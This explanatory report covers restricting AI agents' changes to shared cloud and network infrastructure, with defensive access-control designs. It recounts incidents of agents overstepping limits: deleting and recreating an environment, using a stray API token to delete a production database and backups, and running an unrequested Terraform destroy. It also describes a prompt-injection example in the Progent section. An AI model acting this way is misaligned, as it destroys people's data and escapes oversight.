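# Restricting what AI agents may change in shared computing and network infrastructure

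## How do AI agents change shared compute and network resources?

Cloud computing lets an organisation rent machines, storage and networks from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. To create a virtual machine, enlarge a disk or open a port in a firewall, the customer sends a request to the provider, whose software makes the change. For most of the cloud's history, people wrote these requests or the scripts that generated them. AI agents now write some of them too. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses operations and carries them out through tools, with little or no human input at each step.

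Much of what an agent can change in this way is shared, meaning that more than one team, program or agent relies on it. Machines, disks, subnets (ranges of network addresses), firewalls and quotas can all be shared, even within a single customer's account. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an account in which one team repairs the network, another adds and removes machines as load changes, and a third sets security policy. No team has a complete view, so one may delete a subnet in which another is about to create a machine. The provider receives a stream of separate operations on the same resources and has no record of why anyone wanted them.

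### The routes by which changes arrive

A configuration change is an operation that creates, alters or deletes a shared resource or its settings. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to make such changes, all in use before AI agents. Engineers can click through the provider's web console or, for one-off jobs, type commands in a terminal. They can also write a program with the provider's software development kit, a library that wraps the provider's operations in a language such as Python. Or they can use infrastructure-as-code, where a file declares which resources should exist and a tool works out the changes needed.

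Infrastructure-as-code comes closest to a reviewed plan of change. The leading tool is Terraform. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 62% for its market share in 2025. An engineer writes configuration files that describe, say, three machines, a subnet and a firewall. Terraform keeps a separate state file listing the resources it manages and their attributes as last found in the cloud. The command `terraform plan` lists the actions that would bring the cloud into line with the configuration, and `terraform apply` carries them out. A colleague can read the plan before anything changes, and the configuration files are kept in version control like other code.

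The plan covers only what Terraform manages. Terraform does not detect a subnet that someone creates in the web console, and if someone alters a managed machine by hand, the next `apply` will restore the old setting. Engineers call the gap between the files and the real infrastructure "drift". Yang, Guan and colleagues interviewed a major cloud provider and heard that engineers bypass the code when they need an immediate fix during an incident, want to try several values while tuning performance without deploying each one, or need extra logging for debugging that is hard to express in the code. Companies now use agents during incidents too. An agent that repairs a firewall by direct command causes the same drift as an engineer who does so, and a routine `apply` the next day can undo the repair.

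AI agents act on shared resources through tool calls. The language model emits a structured request, and the software around the model turns it into a command or a cloud operation. Many products use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside tools. In May, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), made its AWS MCP Server generally available. It lets an agent call any AWS operation through a single tool and run Python scripts for multi-step jobs. Google Cloud offers a server that gives agents broad access to its command-line operations. These servers mostly let a new kind of caller use existing operations. According to AWS, its server uses the customer's own credentials, so a call from an agent needs the same permissions as a direct call. The agent works on delegated authority, meaning that it holds permissions only because a person or service has passed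 on some of their own.

All of these routes end at the provider interface, the programming interface through which every configuration change to a cloud, cluster or network device passes. The provider owns the machines and exposes only this interface to the outside, so a console button, a terminal command, a Terraform plan and a tool call must each become one or more requests to it. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues compare this layer to an operating system's system calls, the fixed set of entry points through which a program requests anything from the system. On Microsoft's cloud, Azure, the layer is called Resource Manager. Microsoft explains that it receives the request from whichever tool the customer used, checks who sent it and whether they are allowed to make it, and only then forwards it to the service concerned. The provider can also log changes there whichever route they took, and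 Yang, Guan and colleagues use these logs to recover the changes that Terraform missed. The interface is an obvious place for a reference monitor, a component that checks every request for access and that the requesters cannot alter.

This convergence is limited to operations that manage a resource. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* calls these control-plane operations and distinguishes them from data-plane operations, which use the resource. Creating a virtual machine is a control-plane operation and goes to Resource Manager, but logging in to the machine afterwards is a data-plane operation and does not. Similarly, an agent with the right password can empty a database table without sending Resource Manager anything. The provider interface therefore handles every change to the resource as the provider defines it, but much less of the activity inside it.

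### What agents do with this access

So far, AI agents mostly read information from shared infrastructure rather than change it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on network operations and AI-supported IT operations published up to late August 2026. It found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much thinner evidence for agents that come close to changing configurations. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar situation in telecommunications and data networks, where language models interpret what an operator wants, gather evidence and draft changes, while separate controllers and authorisation systems still control execution.

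The large providers have nevertheless begun to ship agents that can change resources. In Google's own product announcement, *Gemini Cloud Assist*, Bachman and Envid (2026) say that the assistant automates operations through the command line, Terraform and kubectl, the command-line tool for Kubernetes clusters. The investigations it runs unprompted in the background change nothing, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes*. The AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates faults, gained the ability to create and modify resources only on 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*, and customers have to switch that ability on.

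Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent (site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running) describes an illustrative session that follows a typical sequence. A paging service raises an alert for high memory use on an application. The agent acknowledges the alert, checks the monitoring data and finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours. It finds no recent deployments, but its stored notes on past incidents include a similar case that a restart resolved. It then presents this evidence and proposes restarting the application, which an engineer can approve or deny. An engineer approves, and the agent restarts the application, checks that memory use has fallen to 42% and closes the incident. The log records the identity used, the exact operation, the time, the trigger and the result.

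In Review mode, the default, the agent waits for a person's approval before it changes Azure infrastructure. Customers can instead use Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Autonomous mode for non-production systems and for recurring tasks that the customer has come to trust.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, describes an outside test of the AWS agent on two network faults, three days after the agent gained its write operations. Takayama first deleted the firewall rule that let an application connect to its database. The agent investigated and produced a repair plan but could not carry it out, because AWS's list of supported operations for the agent did not include adding an inbound firewall rule, even though the permissions Takayama had granted covered it.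 The second fault was a missing route to a NAT gateway, the device through which machines on a private network reach the internet. This time the agent asked for approval and created the route, and the application recovered. Two runs of a published demonstration by one engineer are too few to show how often the agent gets it right, but they confirm that a product on sale can go from an alert to an applied change.

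### An agent compared with a fixed script

Operations teams automated restarts and resizing with scripts long before language models. A script performs only the operations written into it, so a reviewer can read it beforehand, list everything it could request, and grant exactly those permissions.

Reading a file does not reveal every change an agent might make. Microsoft presents this flexibility as its product's selling point, since the same symptom may lead to a restart one time and a larger machine another, depending on what the agent's investigation finds. The agent can run almost anything the Azure command line can. The product blocks deletion commands and commands to the store of passwords and keys, and it respects administrators' resource locks. Otherwise, only the permissions of the agent's identity limit what it can do. If an administrator grants broad permissions, the agent may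 use any of them, whereas a script would use only those its commands need.

The logs, tickets, manuals and notes from earlier incidents that an agent reads also shape what it requests. Bilal and colleagues name outdated evidence, wrong diagnoses and manipulated prompts among the failures that follow. The wording of a prompt matters too, or at least it did for older models. In 2025 Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave simple Azure tasks to four prototype agents, one per route, built on models of the GPT-4 generation. They ran each creation task eight times with differently worded prompts, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. The command-line agent completed all of its creation tasks, but no agent managed more than about two thirds of the updates to existing machines. Those success rates are now out of date, but one cause of the failures remains because it lies in the cloud platform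 rather than the model. Some updates that sound like a change to one setting involve deleting a resource. To turn a standard Azure machine into a "spot" machine, which costs less but can be taken back by Azure, the agent had to save an image of the old machine, delete the machine and build a new one.

### Rules, dependencies and an example network

An access rule allows or forbids a named party to perform a named operation on a named resource, sometimes under conditions. One example is "the repair agent may restart any machine". A rule set is a collection of rules with a fixed way of combining them, and what an agent may do depends on both the rules and how they are combined. Suppose a second rule forbids the repair agent to restart the database machine. If any "forbid" overrides every "allow", the agent may not restart the database machine. If the first matching rule decides, and the general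 permission comes first in the list, the agent may restart it and the second rule has no effect.

A resource or service has a dependency on another if it stops working correctly when the other changes or disappears. Li and colleagues keep a graph of a cloud account's dependencies, including containment (a machine sits in a subnet), attachment (a disk belongs to a machine), routing and reference. An invariant is a property that must hold before and after every change, such as "the web servers can reach the database".

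For example, a small company network has a web subnet (10.0.1.0/24), a database subnet (10.0.2.0/24), and a staging subnet (10.0.3.0/24), where developers test new versions before release. The "/24" means that the first 24 of an address's 32 bits are fixed, so each subnet spans 256 addresses. The web subnet, for instance, runs from 10.0.1.0 to 10.0.1.255. The production database runs on one machine with one disk, which also holds the backups. A firewall in front of the database has three rules, which it checks in order, applying the first one that matches.

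| Order | From | To | Traffic | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web, 10.0.1.0/24 | Database, 10.0.2.0/24 | TCP port 5432 | Permit |
| 2 | Staging, 10.0.3.0/24 | Database, 10.0.2.0/24 | TCP port 5432 | Permit |
| 3 | Anywhere | Database, 10.0.2.0/24 | Any | Deny |

PostgreSQL, a common database program, normally accepts connections on port 5432. When the staging machine 10.0.3.20 tries to connect to the database on that port, rule 1 does not match because the source is not in the web subnet. Rule 2 matches, so the firewall allows the connection without checking rule 3. If the same machine tries port 22, which serves remote logins, neither permit rule matches and rule 3 blocks it.

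The web servers depend on the database and on rule 1, which admits them. The database depends on its machine and its disk. The backups also depend on that disk, so deleting it destroys both the data and the copies.

These firewall rules determine which machines may connect to the database. The cloud account has separate access rules, which look similar but determine who may edit the firewall. The provider applies them when it receives a request for an edit. An access rule that reads "the agent may modify this firewall" allows the agent to delete rule 1 as well as rule 2.

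Suppose someone asks an agent to stop staging from reaching the production database. Deleting rule 2 would do this, since staging traffic would then fall through to rule 3 while the web servers kept their access. But the instruction does not mention rule 2, and shutting down the database machine, deleting the staging subnet or removing both permits would also satisfy it. Neither the instruction nor the firewall table shows whether anything in staging needs the production data. The agent has to turn the instruction into an operation that names an existing resource, gives any new rule its place in the order and has an effect that can be computed in advance. Until it does, neither the provider nor anyone else has a well-formed request to check.

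## What went wrong when agents could change too much?

A well-formed request can still be disastrous. In the best-documented incidents so far, none of which required a break-in, an agent asked a provider to delete something that existed, and the provider did so because the credentials used allowed it.

Several restrictions might have stopped these deletions. Suppose the repair agent on the example network asks to delete the disk that holds the database. With narrower permissions, the agent could not delete disks. With a dependency check, the provider would look up what relies on the disk, find the running database and refuse. With a confirmation step, the deletion would wait until a person approved it.

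### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, an interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. It affected one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, in mainland China. Most people heard of it only in February 2026, when the Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

GeekWire reported both the Financial Times's account and Amazon's. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed the Kiro agent to make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the paper that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

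Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The misconfiguration was in a role, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do some work. Amazon argued that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool, or with no tool at all. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts. Amazon also stressed that the event was small, saying that it had received no customer enquiries about it and that computing, storage and databases kept working.

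The Financial Times had also reported a second AI-related disruption, a claim Amazon called "entirely false". A spokesperson later gave GeekWire a narrower denial, saying that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS.

The two accounts of the December event differ mostly about blame. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the interruption occurred, and in its rebuttal the company did not deny that Kiro made the change or say what the change was. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, which is a reason to narrow the role, whoever uses it. The need is greater with an agent, which may try operations that the engineer who lent it the role never considered.

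By Amazon's account, the missing restriction was narrower authority. The Financial Times' sources also describe a missing confirmation step, and Amazon has since added mandatory peer review for access to production (the live systems that customers use). It is not publicly known whether Kiro asked for approval and the engineer gave it, or whether someone had turned off the approval request. If the engineer did approve the deletion, a second reviewer is a sensible remedy. But The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer, or whether the new rule covers access by an agent. Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times' sources have described what the environment contained, so it is unclear whether a dependency check would have caught the problem.

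### The PocketOS database

Much more is known about the deletion of a database at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, because both PocketOS and its cloud provider, Railway, published accounts. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a disk. This required an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to show it has permission. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request. The volume held the production database, which the request deleted along with its backups in nine seconds,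 according to Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach its services. In his post, quoted by The Daily WTF, Crane says that the token had authority over Railway's entire programming interface and that nothing warned him of this when he made it. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had account scope, the broadest there is, and concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

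Railway did offer narrower tokens, which worked only in one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. Abdelwahab mentions no way to limit what such a token could do there, although Railway has a separate scheme with finer permissions for outside applications. A token for the production project alone might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume. A token for managing domains needed limits on which operations it could perform as well as on where it worked.

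Nobody gave the agent this token for its task, but the agent could read the file, and Railway's interface accepted a valid token from any caller. In practice, an agent's authority can include every credential it can find, so an administrator who counts only the permissions granted on purpose will underestimate that authority.

The programming interface had no confirmation step either. Deletions made through it took effect immediately and the customer could not reverse them, whereas Railway's web dashboard delayed the same deletion for 48 hours, during which the customer could undo it.

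A dependency check might have stopped the request even though the token was overbroad. The production database was running on the volume, and Crane complained that the backups were stored there too, the same weakness as on the example network. Railway's software did not block the deletion for either reason, and extended it to the backup records. A check would have needed an accurate record of what was using the volume, which providers and customers do not always have.

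Crane later asked the agent why it had done this and published the reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. This is weak evidence of what led to the request, because a model can produce a plausible explanation after the event whether or not it is true, though Jacobs treats the reply as a post-mortem. If the reply is accurate, looking up which environments used the volume would have revealed the mistake before the deletion.

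For a few days the loss looked permanent. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, and Crane spent hours with customers, rebuilding their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, 2026), and Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back. Railway keeps offsite copies in case of disasters such as a data centre failure, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Early reports of permanent data loss are therefore out of date.

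Railway has since changed its programming interface so that every deletion waits 48 hours, and it delays the deletion of backups too. Nobody has to confirm the deletion, so the delay helps only if someone notices in time. That is likely when a live database disappears, but much less likely with an archive that people open twice a year. Railway promised only to review how customers choose the scope of their tokens.

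Crane mostly blamed Railway's design. Abdelwahab focused more on the agent, which had interpreted the task for itself and deleted a database without being told to. They discuss much the same remedies, none of which requires the agent to have better judgement: tokens limited to the permissions a job needs, and deletions that are harder to make or easier to undo.

### Two websites on one Terraform setup

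In the PocketOS case, the agent used a credential nobody had meant it to use. But the developer Alexey Grigorev lost two websites to an agent that was doing roughly the kind of work he had assigned it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* retells his own account.

Grigorev wanted a new site, AI Shipping Labs, to share its AWS infrastructure with an existing one, DataTalks.Club. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, advised against this, but he did not think separate setups were worth the cost and trouble. He had the agent run Terraform without the state file, so Terraform began creating resources that already existed. Grigorev stopped it halfway, asked the agent to identify the duplicates and then uploaded the missing file.

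Grigorev expected the agent to keep removing duplicates. Instead, it ran a Terraform "destroy" operation as the first step in rebuilding everything from scratch. The state file covered both sites, so Terraform deleted both, along with the snapshots he had counted on as backups and a database holding two and a half years of records. AWS support helped restore the data in about a day.

The main thing missing here was a dependency check. Terraform worked as designed and deleted only resources in the state file, but a live site still relied on them, and neither the agent nor Grigorev checked for that first. A confirmation step would probably have helped too, because a plan of the operation would have listed the DataTalks.Club database among the resources to delete.

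Grigorev has since stopped the agent from running Terraform commands. He now reviews each plan and carries out any destructive action himself. He also added deletion protection in both Terraform and his AWS permissions to limit what a mistaken command can do, and planned regular tests of whether his database backups can be restored. This setup is less convenient, since much of the appeal of an agent is that it runs the commands.

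### The television server

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, relying on unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had wiped a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, about a month before its premiere. According to a summary of the report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes, and the agent had permanently deleted the whole project, destroying many hundreds of days of work.

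The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed the loss but denied that AI had caused it. According to The Insider's Russian-language report, *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, a TV4 spokesperson first spoke of a technical failure, and the head of the production company, Mastiff, declined to comment. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting independently, which left open whether a person had been using an AI tool. TV4 later announced that it had investigated and found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) also reports that conclusion. A backup had failed, but the raw footage survived, and TV4 postponed the show to 2027 so that editors could re-edit it.

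The story therefore remains unconfirmed and should not count as an agent incident. On the first day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) called the AI claim disputed. TV4's denial is not conclusive either. The broadcaster commissioned the show, seems to have finished its inquiry within hours, and has kept the details private, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* observed.

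If Aftonbladet's sources are right, giving the agent read-only access to the finished episodes would have prevented it from deleting them. Nobody has said what the agent was supposed to do on the server, so it is hard to judge how much access it needed. If TV4 is right, limiting the human user's account or requiring confirmation before deleting a whole season might have prevented the loss.

### Larger outages had other causes

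These incidents were small compared with the biggest cloud outages of 2026. On 12 November a failure at Microsoft cut off Outlook, Teams and other services in more than 70 countries. It lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), which cites an outside estimate of about $7 billion in losses. The next day Microsoft said the outage was a technical issue "not related to cyber or AI / agents", in a statement that NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026) reprinted.

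Microsoft's preliminary report, as described in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), supports this by explaining how the outage happened. A software defect had entered the company's network gateway servers in July and gone unnoticed. In November, a routine switch of Teams traffic increased the load on those servers while about 14% of their capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the remaining ones and overloaded them too, until more than 80% had failed.

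*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limitations and cooling problems. It also lists drone strikes on AWS data centres in the Middle East and an underground cable fault that cut power to a Google data centre in London.

This comparison is limited because Haranas contrasts these causes with cyberattacks and does not count AI agents as a separate category. A list of the ten largest outages would also miss incidents like the one at PocketOS, however common they are at small companies. The explanations come largely from the providers, some of which sell agents and have a commercial reason not to blame them. The list suggests that agents have not been a leading cause of the largest failures, but it cannot show how often they delete something that a single customer needed.

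Ordinary automation can also make changes that are far too broad. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions another AWS outage, which Amazon attributed to a bug in its automation software. In February 2026, the network company Cloudflare ran a cleanup job to remove unused IP prefixes (blocks of internet addresses). Haranas explains that the job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every prefix. It withdrew about 1,100 prefixes, roughly a quarter of those customers had brought to one of Cloudflare's services, and the disruption lasted six hours. Cloudflare promised more safeguards between customers' configurations and its production network, a better way to reverse changes, and monitoring for changes that spread unusually widely. These measures would apply equally to a request from an agent.

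## Which changes can access rules allow or forbid?

An administrator can narrow an agent's permissions only in ways the rule language supports. Railway, for example, let customers limit a token to one project but apparently not to one kind of operation. In some languages, a rule can specify the operation and the resource but not the values sent with a request. Rule languages also differ in how they resolve conflicts between rules.

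### Rules on a network device

Many routers, switches and firewalls accept changes through NETCONF, a protocol standardised by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), or through RESTCONF, a similar web-based protocol. The device presents its configuration as a tree, in which one branch might hold the firewall rules, with an entry for each. *Network Configuration Access Control Model* (Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018), also known as RFC 8341, is the IETF's standard for restricting who may read or change each part of the tree.

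Under this standard, an administrator sorts users into groups and writes ordered lists of rules, each list applying to one or more groups. An agent logs in under a user name, so it can have a group of its own. Each rule covers either an operation or a path in the tree, including everything below that path. The rule also lists kinds of access (create, read, update, delete or execute) and either permits or denies them.

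When a request arrives, the device first checks whether the user may run the operation. If the operation would change the configuration, the device then checks each entry that the request would create, change or delete. An agent that sends back a large block of configuration with one line altered needs permission only for that line. In both checks, the device goes through the rule lists in order, skips those meant for other groups and stops at the first rule that matches.

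If no rule matches a request, the device applies its defaults. The designer of a device's data model can mark sensitive entries so that nobody may change them, or even read them, without an explicit rule. Three settings cover everything else, and they initially permit reading and executing operations but deny writing. However, the device refuses to delete a whole stored configuration or end another user's session unless a rule permits it.

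Suppose the firewall on the example network works this way, and the administrator gives the repair agent's group two rules, in this order.

| Rule | Path | Access | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| protect-web | The firewall entry that admits the web servers | Create, update, delete | Deny |
| edit-firewall | All firewall entries | Create, update, delete | Permit |

The agent asks to delete the entry that admits staging. Neither rule concerns the edit operation itself, so the execute default lets the request through to the second check. The path in protect-web does not match the staging entry, but edit-firewall does, so the device deletes the entry. If the agent asks to delete the web servers' entry instead, protect-web matches first and the device refuses. With the two rules swapped, edit-firewall would match first and the web servers would lose access to their database. A request to change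 the routing table matches neither rule, so the write default applies and the device refuses it.

The read default gives an agent broad access. At PocketOS, the trouble began when the agent found a token in a file. *Authorization of Knowledge-base Agents in an Intent-based Management Function* (Abdelrazek, Karaçay and Orlić, 2025) proposes the opposite default for agents that manage mobile networks. In this design from the equipment maker Ericsson, every query to the shared store of network facts must pass separate checks on the agent's role, its attributes and its relation to the data, or the system refuses it. The design leaves protection of the devices to other controls.

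The standard also permits executing operations by default, so an agent with no write access can still lock the configuration and prevent anyone else from changing it while the lock lasts. Bierman and Bjorklund note that a device cannot distinguish a lock taken for a good reason from one taken to cause disruption, and suggest that administrators may want to restrict the operation. Agents should not have access to the standard's optional recovery session, which bypasses every rule so that an administrator can repair a rule set that has shut everybody out.

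The rule language also limits control to permitting or denying an operation as a whole, regardless of its input values. Bierman and Bjorklund advise designers to avoid generic operations and to define a separate operation wherever the level of access should differ. Developers of agent tools have often done the opposite, providing one general tool that does whatever its arguments specify.

### Rules in a cloud account

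On Amazon's cloud, access rules are statements in policies, which can belong to a person or role, to a resource, or to a whole organisation. AWS (2025) documents how its software decides on a request within one account:

1. It looks through every policy that applies. If any statement denies the request, the answer is no.
2. It checks the organisation's policies, which set outer limits for whole accounts. Where they exist, they must allow the request.
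3. It checks any policy on the resource itself. An "allow" there can be enough to grant the request at once, depending on how the policy names the caller.
4. It looks for an "allow" in the caller's own policies, known as identity policies.
5. If the caller has a permissions boundary, a policy that caps what an identity can ever do, the boundary must allow the request too.
6. If the caller is using temporary credentials that came with a session policy, that policy must also allow it.

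A request that no policy allows fails by default. The exception is the account's root user, who starts with full access.

An "allow" in either the caller's own policies or the resource's policy is usually enough to permit a change. Boundaries and organisation policies can only reduce what those policies permit. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* calls the first result a "union" of permissions and the second an "intersection". In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user called Shirley has a policy that allows her only to create new users. Her boundary does not include creating users, so she can do nothing.

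The order of statements makes no difference here, so nobody can undo a denial by inserting a "permit" higher in the list, as they could on a NETCONF device. The drawback is that exceptions are awkward. If one statement denies the deletion of all disks, a second statement that allows deleting staging disks has no effect, so the administrator must write the exception into the denial.

A boundary is a weaker guarantee than a denial, though both appear to block the same request. If the agent's boundary omits an action on a storage resource, but the resource's policy grants that action directly to the agent's session, AWS allows it. An explicit "deny" would have stopped the request in the first step, so the administrator should explicitly deny anything an agent must never do.

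AWS also lets administrators treat an agent differently from the person whose credentials it uses. Requests that come through Amazon's own MCP servers carry a mark, and the AWS Security Blog gives a short policy that denies every marked request. An organisation could instead deny only marked requests to delete things, so that its engineers could still delete things themselves.

According to the AWS Security Blog, tool servers that customers run themselves do not add the mark. Customers have to change the server's code so that it attaches its own tag, then write rules that check for that tag. An agent that reaches AWS through an unmodified server looks just like its user. Rules can also stop working. Some customers used to block the AWS MCP Server by denying actions specific to it, but AWS now warns that those actions "no longer have any effect", so the denials still in their policies block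 nothing.

### Rules written for one task

Both languages attach permissions to an identity, regardless of its current task, so an agent that repairs networks one day and resizes disks the next needs both sets of permissions all the time. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent a new rule set for each task. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the arguments of a call, using exact values, wildcards or text patterns. A program between the agent and its tools blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error, so the agent can try something else.

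Writing such rules by hand for every task would be impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's instruction and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice lists. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The email asks for recent messages to be summarized and the summary posted to the chat service Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting. When the agent finds the right Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient.

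One of the recent messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in data that the agent reads, hoping the model will obey it. The model that drafts the rules may also be fooled and propose a rule that allows the forwarding.

Progent therefore checks each rule change the model drafts with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a tool call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If there is none, the change only narrows the agent's permissions, and Progent applies it. If there is one, the change needs approval, either from a person or from a fixed setting, such as one that refuses every expansion. A misled model cannot expand the agent's access on its own unless the setting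 approves every expansion.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which tests agents on office tasks such as email and banking, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. But repairing a firewall is very different from summarizing email, so these results may not carry over to infrastructure work. Progent's guarantee is also relative to the agent's initial rules. If the model's first draft of those rules lets the agent delete any disk, Progent will allow it to do so.

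*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines permissions over resources instead of tool arguments. A permission pairs an action with a path such as `Year(2026)::Month(October)`, and a permission for the whole year includes every month in it. Each application's developers supply the code that works out which permissions a call needs, and a function that subtracts the permissions the agent has from those the call needs.

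The method would also work for a network. Suppose an agent needs to write to the whole staging subnet, 10.0.3.0 to 10.0.3.255, and holds one permission for the lower half of those addresses and another for the upper half. AC4A subtracts the lower half, which leaves 10.0.3.128 to 10.0.3.255, and then the upper half, which leaves nothing, so it allows the call. If any address had remained, AC4A would have refused. The application's developers must write the subtraction function correctly, because subtracting too little blocks legitimate requests and subtracting too much lets forbidden ones through. Sharma and Grossman have tried the system on tic-tac-toe and flight booking, but not on infrastructure.

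Rules over resources are simpler to write when several tools can do the same thing. If three tools can each delete a disk, AC4A needs only one permission for the disk, provided the application has described all three tools correctly. Progent blocks all three tools by default, but allowing deletion for some disks requires a matching condition for each tool.

Progent and AC4A both need information about what a call will do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, lists "tool semantics" as a key dependency for Progent's kind of check and "application models" as a key dependency for AC4A's. The general-purpose tool in the AWS MCP Server is a hard case, because a rule that names only the tool must either allow or block every operation the tool can perform. Conditions on the tool's arguments help when the argument is an operation's name. When the argument is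 a Python script, no text pattern can reliably predict which operations the script will send, so the useful check is the one AWS makes when it receives each operation.

### Delegated authority as an intersection

When an agent acts for a user, the changes it can make depend on whose permissions count. If only the agent's permissions count, a junior employee can ask an agent with broader permissions to do something the employee isn't allowed to do. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats it as central to agents. If only the user's permissions count, the agent can do everything its user can, which is how Kiro came to have an engineer's overly broad role.

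The usual answer is to require that every party allow the request:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent role's permissions ∩ scope of the task

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the items common to all the sets it joins. Suppose an engineer may read and edit everything and delete disks. The agent's role allows it to read everything and edit firewall rules. The engineer gives the agent a task limited to staging.

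| Request | User | Agent's role | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a staging machine's logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Edit a firewall rule in staging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Edit a firewall rule in production | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Resize a staging machine | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Delete a staging disk | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |

The engineer and the role both have permission to read everything and edit firewall rules. With these permissions limited to staging, the agent can do both only there. The engineer can also delete disks, but the agent cannot, because the role lacks that permission.

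Surapani and colleagues say that in a well-formed system, an agent that delegates work to another agent can pass on all or some of the permissions it received, but cannot add any.

On AWS, an administrator can build most of this from existing features. The role's identity policy gives the agent its permissions, and a session policy passed with the temporary credentials can limit those permissions to the task. Accounting for the user's permissions is harder, because when the agent has its own role, AWS evaluates that role and does not check the user's permissions unless someone has arranged for that.

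How well the intersection works depends on how the resources are labeled. On the example network, the rule that admits traffic from staging is on the production database's firewall, so an agent confined to staging could not delete it, even if its task was to cut staging off from production. Blocking the deletion may well be right, since it changes a production firewall, but the engineer who set the scope probably did not foresee the refusal. More generally, Zhou and Zhang note that an agent often finds out which operations it needs only after it has started, and that different routes to the same goal need different permissions. A tight scope will sometimes block the job, and loosening it will allow operations the job does not need.

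### Microsoft's network agents

The most detailed account of such rules in use on shared infrastructure comes from Microsoft. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes eight months of production use on a cloud network that spans hundreds of data centres. The system governed more than 20 specialised agents, which shared over 30 tools with 123 human users. A request had to pass five layers of permission, any of which could block it.

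| Layer | What it limits | Example from the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Who may use the system | The caller must belong to a security group |
| Tool | Which services | An agent may use the network map but not the device proxy |
| Function | Which operations | It may look up a device but not update its configuration |
| Parameter | Which values | The environment may not match a pattern for production |
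| Execution context | Under what circumstances | Only during an active incident, and at most ten devices |

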